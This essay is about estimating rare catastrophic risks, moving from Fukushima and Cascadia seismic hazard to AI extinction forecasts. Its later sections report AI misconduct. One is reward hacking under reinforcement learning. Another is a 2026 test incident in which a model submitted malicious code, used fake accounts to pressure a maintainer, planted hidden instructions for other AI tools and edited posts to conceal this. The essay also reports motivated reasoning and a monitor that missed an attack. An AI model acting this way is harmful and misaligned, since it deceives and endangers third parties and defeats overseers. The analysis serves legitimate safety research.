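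Decision-makers also ask for a precedent. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, in *Warnings* (2017), call this "initial occurrence syndrome", the tendency to dismiss a disaster because it has never happened before. Okamura is one of their examples. They chose their case histories because the warnings came true, so the cases can't show how often the same scepticism is correct. Fukushima is also an awkward example of a first occurrence, because geologists had uncovered a precedent, the Jogan tsunami, and the people who demanded one discounted it.

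A related habit is to trust experience over description. The geographer Robert Kates (1962) interviewed people on American flood plains and called them "prisoners of their experience". The floods they had lived through set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth preparing for. In its first design, TEPCO similarly assumed that the 1960 tsunami was the largest to expect. After an earthquake shook another of its plants in 2007, the company built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi and installed a fire system that could also pump water into the reactors. But it responded to the 2008 calculation with more studies.

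*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) compared people who read the odds of a loss with people who learned them by pressing buttons and watching the results. Both groups chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Accepting the certain loss is like paying for insurance, and 64% of those who read the odds did so, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling. The samplers typically tried each option about seven times, and someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Much of the difference therefore comes from the same problem as a short historical record, which can easily omit a rare event.

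The experiment does not fit TEPCO exactly, because Muto had a description with numbers. In a closer match, Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2011) gave people both a description of the odds and repeated experience. The description had little influence once experience built up. But financial motives alone could explain much of what TEPCO did. A 10-metre wall was expensive, and admitting that the plant needed one might have forced the company to close the plant until the wall was built.

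### The charge of hindsight

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24% said yes. Another group read the same facts but was also told that the flood had occurred, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Judges and authors who write about Fukushima can make the same mistake.

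One remedy for hindsight bias is to rely only on what people wrote and did before March 2011. The Japan Atomic Power Company, which ran the Tokai Daini plant farther south, had the same assessment, and some of its staff asked why TEPCO was putting the problem off. Although the company agreed to leave the assessment out of its formal safety report, in December 2008 it began building an embankment and installing flood doors that went partly beyond what the report required. The High Court thought the doors inadequate, but the work shows that a utility could take the warning seriously without knowing what would happen.

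A reasonable credence for 2008 can be estimated by multiplying the 6% by the seismologists' average weight of 0.6, which gives a 3.6% chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima within 30 years. If we assume, only for illustration, that a quarter of such earthquakes would have flooded the main buildings, the chance of a flood was about 1%. TEPCO had a much lower figure from a 2004 study, which put the yearly chance of a 10-metre wave at one reactor just below 1 in 100,000, or about 0.03% in 30 years. But the method was still experimental, and when consultants repeated the study with newer methods, the estimate they delivered in late March 2011 was about ten times higher.

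TEPCO's managers had a calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami and could not refute the assumption behind it, yet they left the plant with defences for about 6 metres while they waited for a better answer. That is a fairer criticism than saying they should have predicted a magnitude 9 earthquake, which most seismologists thought the fault could not produce. How serious their mistake was depends partly on how many equally credible warnings at other plants came to nothing, and nobody has counted them.

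## Expert probabilities without a reference class

The weight of 0.6 given to tsunami earthquakes anywhere along the Japan Trench was an average of opinions from a survey of seismologists. Nearly twenty years earlier, consultants had collected opinions about Cascadia in much more detail for a utility that needed to know how strongly the ground might shake at a nuclear plant site in Satsop, in western Washington.

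### Fourteen experts on one fault

Geomatrix Consultants' *Seismic Hazards Assessment for WNP-3, Satsop, Washington* (1988) describes interviews with 14 experts, among them Heaton, Kanamori and John Adams. The interviews took place in the summer of 1986 and lasted about five hours each, and the team called the experts again in the autumn of 1987. The interviewers asked for reasons as well as probabilities, let the experts skip questions outside their field, and told them to ignore what an earthquake might do to the plant.

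Nearly all the experts were certain that the sinking plate could produce significant earthquakes, because it had done so in recent decades. They had no record of a significant earthquake on the boundary between the plates, and their probabilities that it could produce one ranged from below 1% to about 95%. The average was 54%, with clusters near 0, 50% and 100%. Ten of the experts also estimated the coupling, the share of the plates' movement that earthquakes release. Those estimates averaged 0.4 but clustered at both ends of the scale. When Kevin Coppersmith, the project manager, presented preliminary results to the federal council in April 1987, Shearer recorded no consensus on whether the boundary was active. The council's members were just as divided.

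The average coupling was a poor guide. Geomatrix Consultants calculated that a coupling of 0.4 implied a great earthquake about every 200 years, but the six experts who relied at least partly on geological traces gave intervals centred on about 500 years, the figure geologists use now. The experts' reasons were more useful than the average because they showed where the experts disagreed. Some thought sea-floor sediment layers were highly conclusive evidence of earthquakes, while others thought they were merely suggestive, so a utility that wanted a better answer could have paid for more sediment cores.

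The company weighted every expert equally because it had no compelling reason to think any of them a better judge than the rest. It still had to use its own judgement when some experts skipped the question of how large an earthquake the boundary could produce. Two experts had answered that it could produce nothing much above magnitude 6. The analysts left those low figures out when they filled in the missing answers, reasoning that most specialists would not share them.

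Disagreement between the experts accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in the final hazard estimate, but a decision-maker could still have learned something from their answers. Suppose that the boundary, if active, has a great earthquake every 500 years on average. The chance of one during a plant's 40-year life is then 7.7%, and multiplying by the experts' average credence of 54% that the boundary is active gives about 4%. An expert who was 25% sure would get 2%, and one who was 95% sure would get 7%. Two of the fourteen experts were less than 10% sure, and the rest were at least 25% sure. If the utility's rule had been to strengthen the plant against any risk above 1%, twelve of the fourteen would have supported strengthening it, whereas a 4% threshold would have split them.

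### The case against extinction probabilities

Estimates of the risk from AI also vary widely, and nobody can resolve the disagreement by drilling geological cores. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data supported the figure.

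Narayanan and Kapoor had made a fuller version of this objection in 2024. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust a subjective estimate, and that all three fail for AI. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

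Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes gives the chance of catching a suspect as exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Scientists can similarly calculate asteroid risk from known physics. Some researchers have estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming that it must match the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the estimate does not address loss of control.

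That leaves subjective estimates, which they call guesses. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. A good track record might make up for a missing explanation, but they argue that nobody can have a track record for events like this. They object to basing policy on these estimates, but not, in principle, to giving probabilities to unique events.

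### Reference classes and theories for AI

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, answered the point about induction by building the reference classes anyway. Depending on which past cases one uses and how one combines them, they put the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Some of the classes, with their weighted averages over fifty years, are:

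| Past cases | Extinction risk they suggest | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics | 0.005% | AI could pursue goals, so it may do more damage than an accident |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | Extends a record of small incidents to 8 billion deaths |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | Someone has to decide which inventions count |
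| The arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI |

These figures depend heavily on method. The cases of new species give 6.7% with an ordinary weighted average but only 0.5% with a geometric one, which puts less weight on the highest values. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the third row comes largely from the prior. Under the prior Freitas-Groff used, the chance that the next invention causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions that did not. After seven inventions, that chance would be about 6%, whereas Laplace's rule would give 11%.

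Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparisons a high or low estimate needs. Someone who fears extinction is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, and an opponent can then ask whether AI would compete with people for the same things. Reference classes are useful for this kind of argument, but the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, so a government can't use it to determine the risk.

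A theory can also be informative without producing a probability. Savage's strain measurements moved Dieterich strongly toward expecting a great earthquake in Cascadia, though they did not give the chance of one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any forecast that allows for a flawed model is a guess, but the same is true of the correction to the collider safety case.

Seismologists have faced this problem and kept using expert judgement. In *Using expert opinion for assessing seismic hazard in low-seismicity areas*, McGuire (1994) argued that where earthquakes are too rare to reveal the hazard, analysts must rely on subjective judgement that they define and document properly. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) reported that disagreement among experts had led to disagreement over how much shaking engineers should design a site to withstand, and in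 response they gave guidance on running expert panels.

The Satsop experts had more evidence than forecasters of AI extinction have. They disagreed about whether and how often the plate boundary slipped in earthquakes, but they had measurements of the plate's speed and shape, and they could study other subduction zones. Forecasters of AI extinction have to guess at most of the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasters' numbers deserve less confidence, but it doesn't follow that the numbers are worthless.

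### Numbers compared with words

An expert who describes a risk in words instead of numbers is still guessing how likely it is. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that is just as vague.

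Numerical probabilities also show how much forecasters change their minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. A reader of newspaper headlines over those weeks would have struggled to tell how far opinion had moved.

Stating probabilities as numbers also makes inconsistent beliefs easier to notice. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious warning incident in the next few years, which would raise their estimate to 30%. Then getting through those years without an incident must lower it to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Anyone who would become more worried after an incident but no less worried without one has made a mistake, which is hard to notice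 when the risk is described only in words.

Numbers can also mislead. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite her, would apply that label to a figure about a thousand times lower. Details can also get lost in reporting, as when Shendruk quotes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030". A probability may be no clearer than "meaningful risk" unless it comes with a date, a definition of the event and some reasons.

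### Whether anyone could detect an overestimate

The most technical part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns track records. They imagine two forecasters who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so it overstates every smaller risk, some enormously.

To compare the two, they use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let ε be the 1% floor. Only a fraction ε of the events are rare enough for the two forecasters to differ, and on those the better one's average lead is also proportional to ε, because both score well whenever nothing happens. The overall lead per event is therefore proportional to ε², or 1 in 10,000. Luck also affects the scores, and its effect on an average over N forecasts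 shrinks only as 1/√N. Detecting the lead therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which is a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

That calculation assumes that the forecasters answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both almost equally and largely cancel out. About 100,000 forecasts would then give the better forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 forecasts would be enough. Gross errors would show up in even fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Probably none will happen, and by the rule of three that is good evidence that 1% was too high.

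But nobody has 300 resolved cases that resemble human extinction, and skill at forecasting rare bank failures might not carry over to forecasting extinction. So Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for extinction, but mainly because there are too few cases, not because scoring rules can't detect exaggerated small risks.

The lack of past cases makes low estimates just as hard to test. A forecaster who gives AI extinction one chance in a million has no relevant track record either, and supporting that figure from the record alone would take about three million independent trials without an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also an untested judgement about probabilities. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set that possibility aside because they think people who want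 to restrict AI should have to justify their estimates. That is an argument about who bears the burden of proof in policy, not evidence that the risk is low.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upward, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad logarithmic score. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% does best by reporting the average, about 5%. This is the right probability for someone that uncertain, even though it looks inflated next to the lower figure.

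### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the tournament's 5th and 95th percentiles at about one in a million and 37%.

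Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of these disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

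The tournament also asked questions that time could settle. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI:

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
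| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four together. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. A ratio between 2 and 4 to 1, about what each result gives alone, is more reasonable, and it concerns the pace of AI progress, not its danger. Across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' misses are a reason to distrust their views on how fast AI will improve, and so to give less weight to any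 low estimate of the risk that depended on slow progress.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on tests of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

### Panels and surveys since then

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly in a three-year project, described in *Introducing LEAP*. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best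 humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way makes part of the answer testable because people can observe the pace of progress, although the figures of 2% and 10% for 2100 are still guesses. A person who accepts those figures and thinks the rapid scenario has a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 4%. If new systems lead them to raise that chance to 75%, they should raise their estimate of the overall risk to 8%.

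Experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely on the chance of a smaller catastrophe, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. People will be able to check those forecasts, but accurate ones would not show that anyone can forecast extinction.

Other surveys are harder to interpret. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who consider the risk tiny are unlikely to attend such a summit, so the figure reflects who was there as well as the evidence. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping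 frontier AI. That is a policy preference, which someone could hold while putting the risk of catastrophe at 1%, if they thought 1% was too high.

The wording of a question also matters. After publishing early results, the institute had to correct one of them because it had asked people to predict what others would conclude but had reported the answer as a plain probability.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

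Some philosophers and statisticians would let a person answer with an imprecise probability, a range of credences with no single best figure. Someone might say that the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is between 0.1% and 10% and decline to be more exact. In the Satsop study, an engineer could still calculate an average from the bands because every expert's answer had a weight, but an imprecise probability has no such weights.

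New evidence shifts both ends of the range of estimates. If an incident is five times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, Bayes' rule turns 0.1% into 0.5% and 10% into 36%. The odds at the top are still 111 times the odds at the bottom. Evidence can therefore raise every expert's estimate without changing the ratio between their odds, if they all agree on how strong it is. To narrow the range, they need a reason to reject some of the initial estimates.

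A range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the disaster's probability is 0.1%, the precaution is worth $0.5 billion, and if it is 10%, the precaution is worth $50 billion. A precaution that costs less than $0.5 billion is therefore worth buying at every probability in the range, and one that costs more than $50 billion is worth buying at none. Between those prices, the decision depends on which probability is used. With the same evidence, a cautious government might use the highest and spend up to $50 billion, while one reluctant to intervene might use the lowest and spend no more than $0.5 billion.

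The ends of the range are also precise numbers that somebody has to choose. If the top were 5% instead of 10%, the cautious government's limit would fall from $50 billion to $25 billion. Widening the range to be safe makes it less useful, and a range from 0 to 100% would not rule out any precaution that could be worth its cost.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a further difficulty about choices made one after another. Suppose your probability range for some accident is 0.1% to 10%. One bet pays you $99 if the accident happens and costs you $1 if it doesn't. Another costs you $98 if it happens and pays you $2 if it doesn't. Each bet has an expected loss at one end of your range, so if you accept only bets with an expected gain across the whole range, you will refuse both. Together they would have earned you $1 whether or not the accident happened. If you know that both offers are coming,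 you can judge them as a pair and accept. A government that has to decide on one AI rule before it knows what the next will be cannot always judge the two together.

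## What the evidence on AI catastrophe amounts to

Experts who disagree about AI risk have read much the same published evidence. That evidence includes no count of past AI catastrophes, so the value of each item depends on its likelihood ratio for high risk against low risk. Risk is high, in this sense, if systems trained roughly as they are today would probably cause a catastrophe once they became capable enough, and low if they probably would not.

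### How training could reward the wrong thing

Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more common. The grader, often a program or another model, makes mistakes. If a model writes software that passes its tests only because the code contains the expected answers, the grader may give it full marks, and training then makes such cheating more common. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take such shortcuts and play down problems in their work.

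Suppose a model has two habits, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader will score highly. In 95% of tasks, both lead to the same work. In the other 5%, the grader is wrong and only the second habit is rewarded. If each extra reward makes a habit 1% more common relative to the other, then over 10,000 tasks the score-seeking habit is rewarded 500 extra times and becomes about 145 times (1.01⁵⁰⁰) more common relative to the other. If the grader were wrong in only 2.5% of tasks, the factor would be 12. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a small, steady error in grading could turn a rare habit into the main one.

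Variety in training may also matter. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works on only one kind of task brings far less reward when that kind makes up a hundredth of the training instead of all of it, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on every task. In an earlier toy model, from *Physics of RL*, enough variety similarly let reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it was at the start.

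But sincere helpfulness also works across varied tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour score-seeking. Whether training favours score-seeking depends on how often the grader is wrong and whether the model can detect those errors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that models will develop such motives, partly because developers can change the training so that well-behaved models score almost as highly.

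A plausible mechanism for catastrophe is only modest evidence by itself, since people can describe one for many technologies that turn out to be safe. But this mechanism predicts that models should give more weight to their graders as training goes on, and experiments can test that.

### Testing whether models side with their graders

The difficulty is that a helpful model and a score-seeking one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader liked list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a repeated operation in the Python language, while users preferred the longer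 for-loop. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the team calculated:

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy wrote comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap. Using two opposing authorities matters because a model might write more comprehensions simply because it had read a lot about them.

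The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow over the course of training. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed much less. In a separate illustration, a late version answered 4 when a request for a random odd number came with a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones.

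The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the task then turned out to be impossible without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This made little difference to the early version.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the measurement on models whose behavior they already knew. Redwood Research had trained one open model to exploit its graders, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had learned the behavior only weakly.

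The growing gap is good evidence that reinforcement learning encourages score-seeking, at least in that training run, since the gap should otherwise have stayed roughly flat. It is much weaker evidence of catastrophe. The versions lacked the safety training that a released model would get, and writing code in the style the grader scores highest is harmless.

Other experiments suggest that developers can correct misbehaviour in AI models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test also improved the score, but that improvement did not carry over to separate audits. The result from the advice training is more encouraging because giving advice is quite unlike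 the situations in the test, so the improvement is hard to explain as the models only learning to pass it.

Even so, in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model is about as likely to score near zero on one test whether its training works everywhere or only in situations like that test, but only training that works everywhere would make a catastrophe much less likely.

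The UK's AI Security Institute tested for a more specific kind of misconduct, sabotage of AI safety research by a model. It reportedly found no unprompted sabotage in 297 scenarios. By the rule of three, this excludes a rate above about 1% in similar scenarios with 95% confidence, assuming the scenarios were independent and the models did not behave better because they recognised a test.

### The attack of July 2026

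In late July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well seven AI models could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Its *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which a model took action against real people and organisations outside the test. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

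In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to make other people's AI coding tools run harmful code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute's security team noticed only when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the test within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

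Whether this event counts as a near miss depends on its cause, and there is a fair case for calling it a contained fault. The institute had asked the model to hack something, given it internet access and removed the filters, and Willison (2026) found the outcome unsurprising given this setup. In some runs, a badly configured prompt gave the model the false impression that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people. It never tried to break out of the isolated machine it ran on, and all its actions served its assigned task. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that this and similar incidents at AI companies had different causes, and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

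The first reason to treat these runs as a warning is that nobody had requested the deception. In some runs the model took unsanctioned action even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. One agent also left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. The failure of the deception is poor evidence of a safety margin, because a more capable model might have fooled the maintainer. Shuttle flights that survived O-ring damage before *Challenger* were poor evidence of safety in the same way.

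The most reassuring explanation would be that Mythos 5 was simply confused. It repeatedly wrote that the maintainer was a character in the exercise, and if that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the model from the point just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The investigators added corrections to the summary, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach anyone.

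With 16 corrections, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when asked directly after about four corrections, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the model came out in June 2026. Every bad argument the investigators catalogued supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions, so Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated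 reasoning, probably to finish the task.

In July, Anthropic described three similar incidents, in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests, as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after further study, and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. In one of the incidents, the fault was not contained. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

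These follow-up experiments make honest confusion an unlikely explanation for the July attack, but they don't show that Mythos 5 had any goal beyond completing the exercise. An incident of this sort was very likely by now if the risk of catastrophe is high, and still fairly likely if the risk is low, given a hard hacking task, an open internet connection and no filters. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 might be reasonable, but a ratio of 50 would require a reason to think that safe AI development would almost never produce such an incident.

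### How far the behaviour extends

To see whether the attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an uninvolved third party. They also recorded the reasons the models most often gave for stopping short:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to a third party | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
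| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops only at an obstacle may attack once it can get past that obstacle. The attack rate did rise with capability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

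Anthropic's models, by contrast, improved after Mythos 5, and the company found the same trend when it replicated the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of those runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Even 30% is far above the figures of 1% or less in the institute's exercises, which shows how much a rate depends on the details of the test.

### What safe use so far can exclude

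OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe. Suppose people have used such systems for a total of 100 billion user-weeks, where a user-week is one person's use in one week. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 catastrophes per 100 billion user-weeks, or about 1 per 33 billion, a rate that looks extremely safe.

But 1.2 billion people will add about 62 billion user-weeks in the next year. At the upper bound, that would mean 1.9 expected catastrophes and an 85% chance of at least one. Dividing the record into billions of small trials makes the risk per trial tiny, but next year will also contain billions of trials, so the total risk for the year can still be large. The record does show that an ordinary conversation with a present system is very unlikely to set off a disaster.

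Most people who worry about AI catastrophe expect it to come from systems that are more capable than today's or have more freedom to act. If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost as probable as it would be if the risk were low. If the chance of no catastrophe up to now was 95% with high risk and 100% with low risk, someone who began with a 1% credence in high risk would end at about 0.95%. The rule of three also assumes a constant rate, and that assumption fails here because each new model changes the process that might produce a catastrophe.

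The record is more useful for lesser misconduct, if somebody notices it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026 that came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training rather than from customers, and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. Those four involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts.

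That rate and the institute's nine runs out of 43 are both correct, but they describe different conditions. In most of the 481 million runs, the model had no difficult hacking task and no way to reach the internet. The low rate is reassuring about typical runs, but it is almost irrelevant to a model that has a hard task, a reason to break the rules and a way to do it. Whether AI becomes more dangerous depends partly on how often people put models in that position.

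### The sceptics' objections

Sceptics say that researchers contrive tests to produce bad behaviour. A model that has to choose between failing a task and breaking a rule will sometimes break the rule, and few users will ever create such a choice. This is a good reason not to treat 60% as a forecast of how Mythos 5 behaves at work, but a weaker reason to ignore the tests, because engineers also learn about a bridge by loading it beyond its normal traffic.

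Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Anthropic recounts how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. The incident did far less harm than a successful attack on the software would have done, but nobody had set it up as a test. In August, UK AISI saw no clear sign of activity like the July attack outside testing.

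Another objection is that models recognise tests, which can bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no harm to follow. In 89% of its runs in the institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its score of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave unusually well. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests, and a score near zero from such a model has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it weak evidence either way.

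However, being in a simulation, or claiming to be, does not fully excuse a model's misconduct. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real. The institute recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

Selective reporting can make a rare failure look common. Suppose researchers try 100 set-ups, and even a well-behaved model has a 3% chance of misbehaving in each. The chance of at least one alarming result is 95%. If the researchers publish only the alarming result, readers learn almost nothing about the model, because they would probably have seen such a report even if the model were well-behaved. Some published work is open about this kind of search. For example, Anthropic describes its summer 2026 research as what it found when it actively looked for serious misconduct.

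The remedy is to publish the number of attempts, as the institute did with its 122 runs and 100 exercises. Selection can also hide a product's failures, because the company may not want to publicise them and can't report those it never noticed. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as the PyPI attack. An offline monitor designed to detect sabotage and recklessness would have missed that attack too, because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning.

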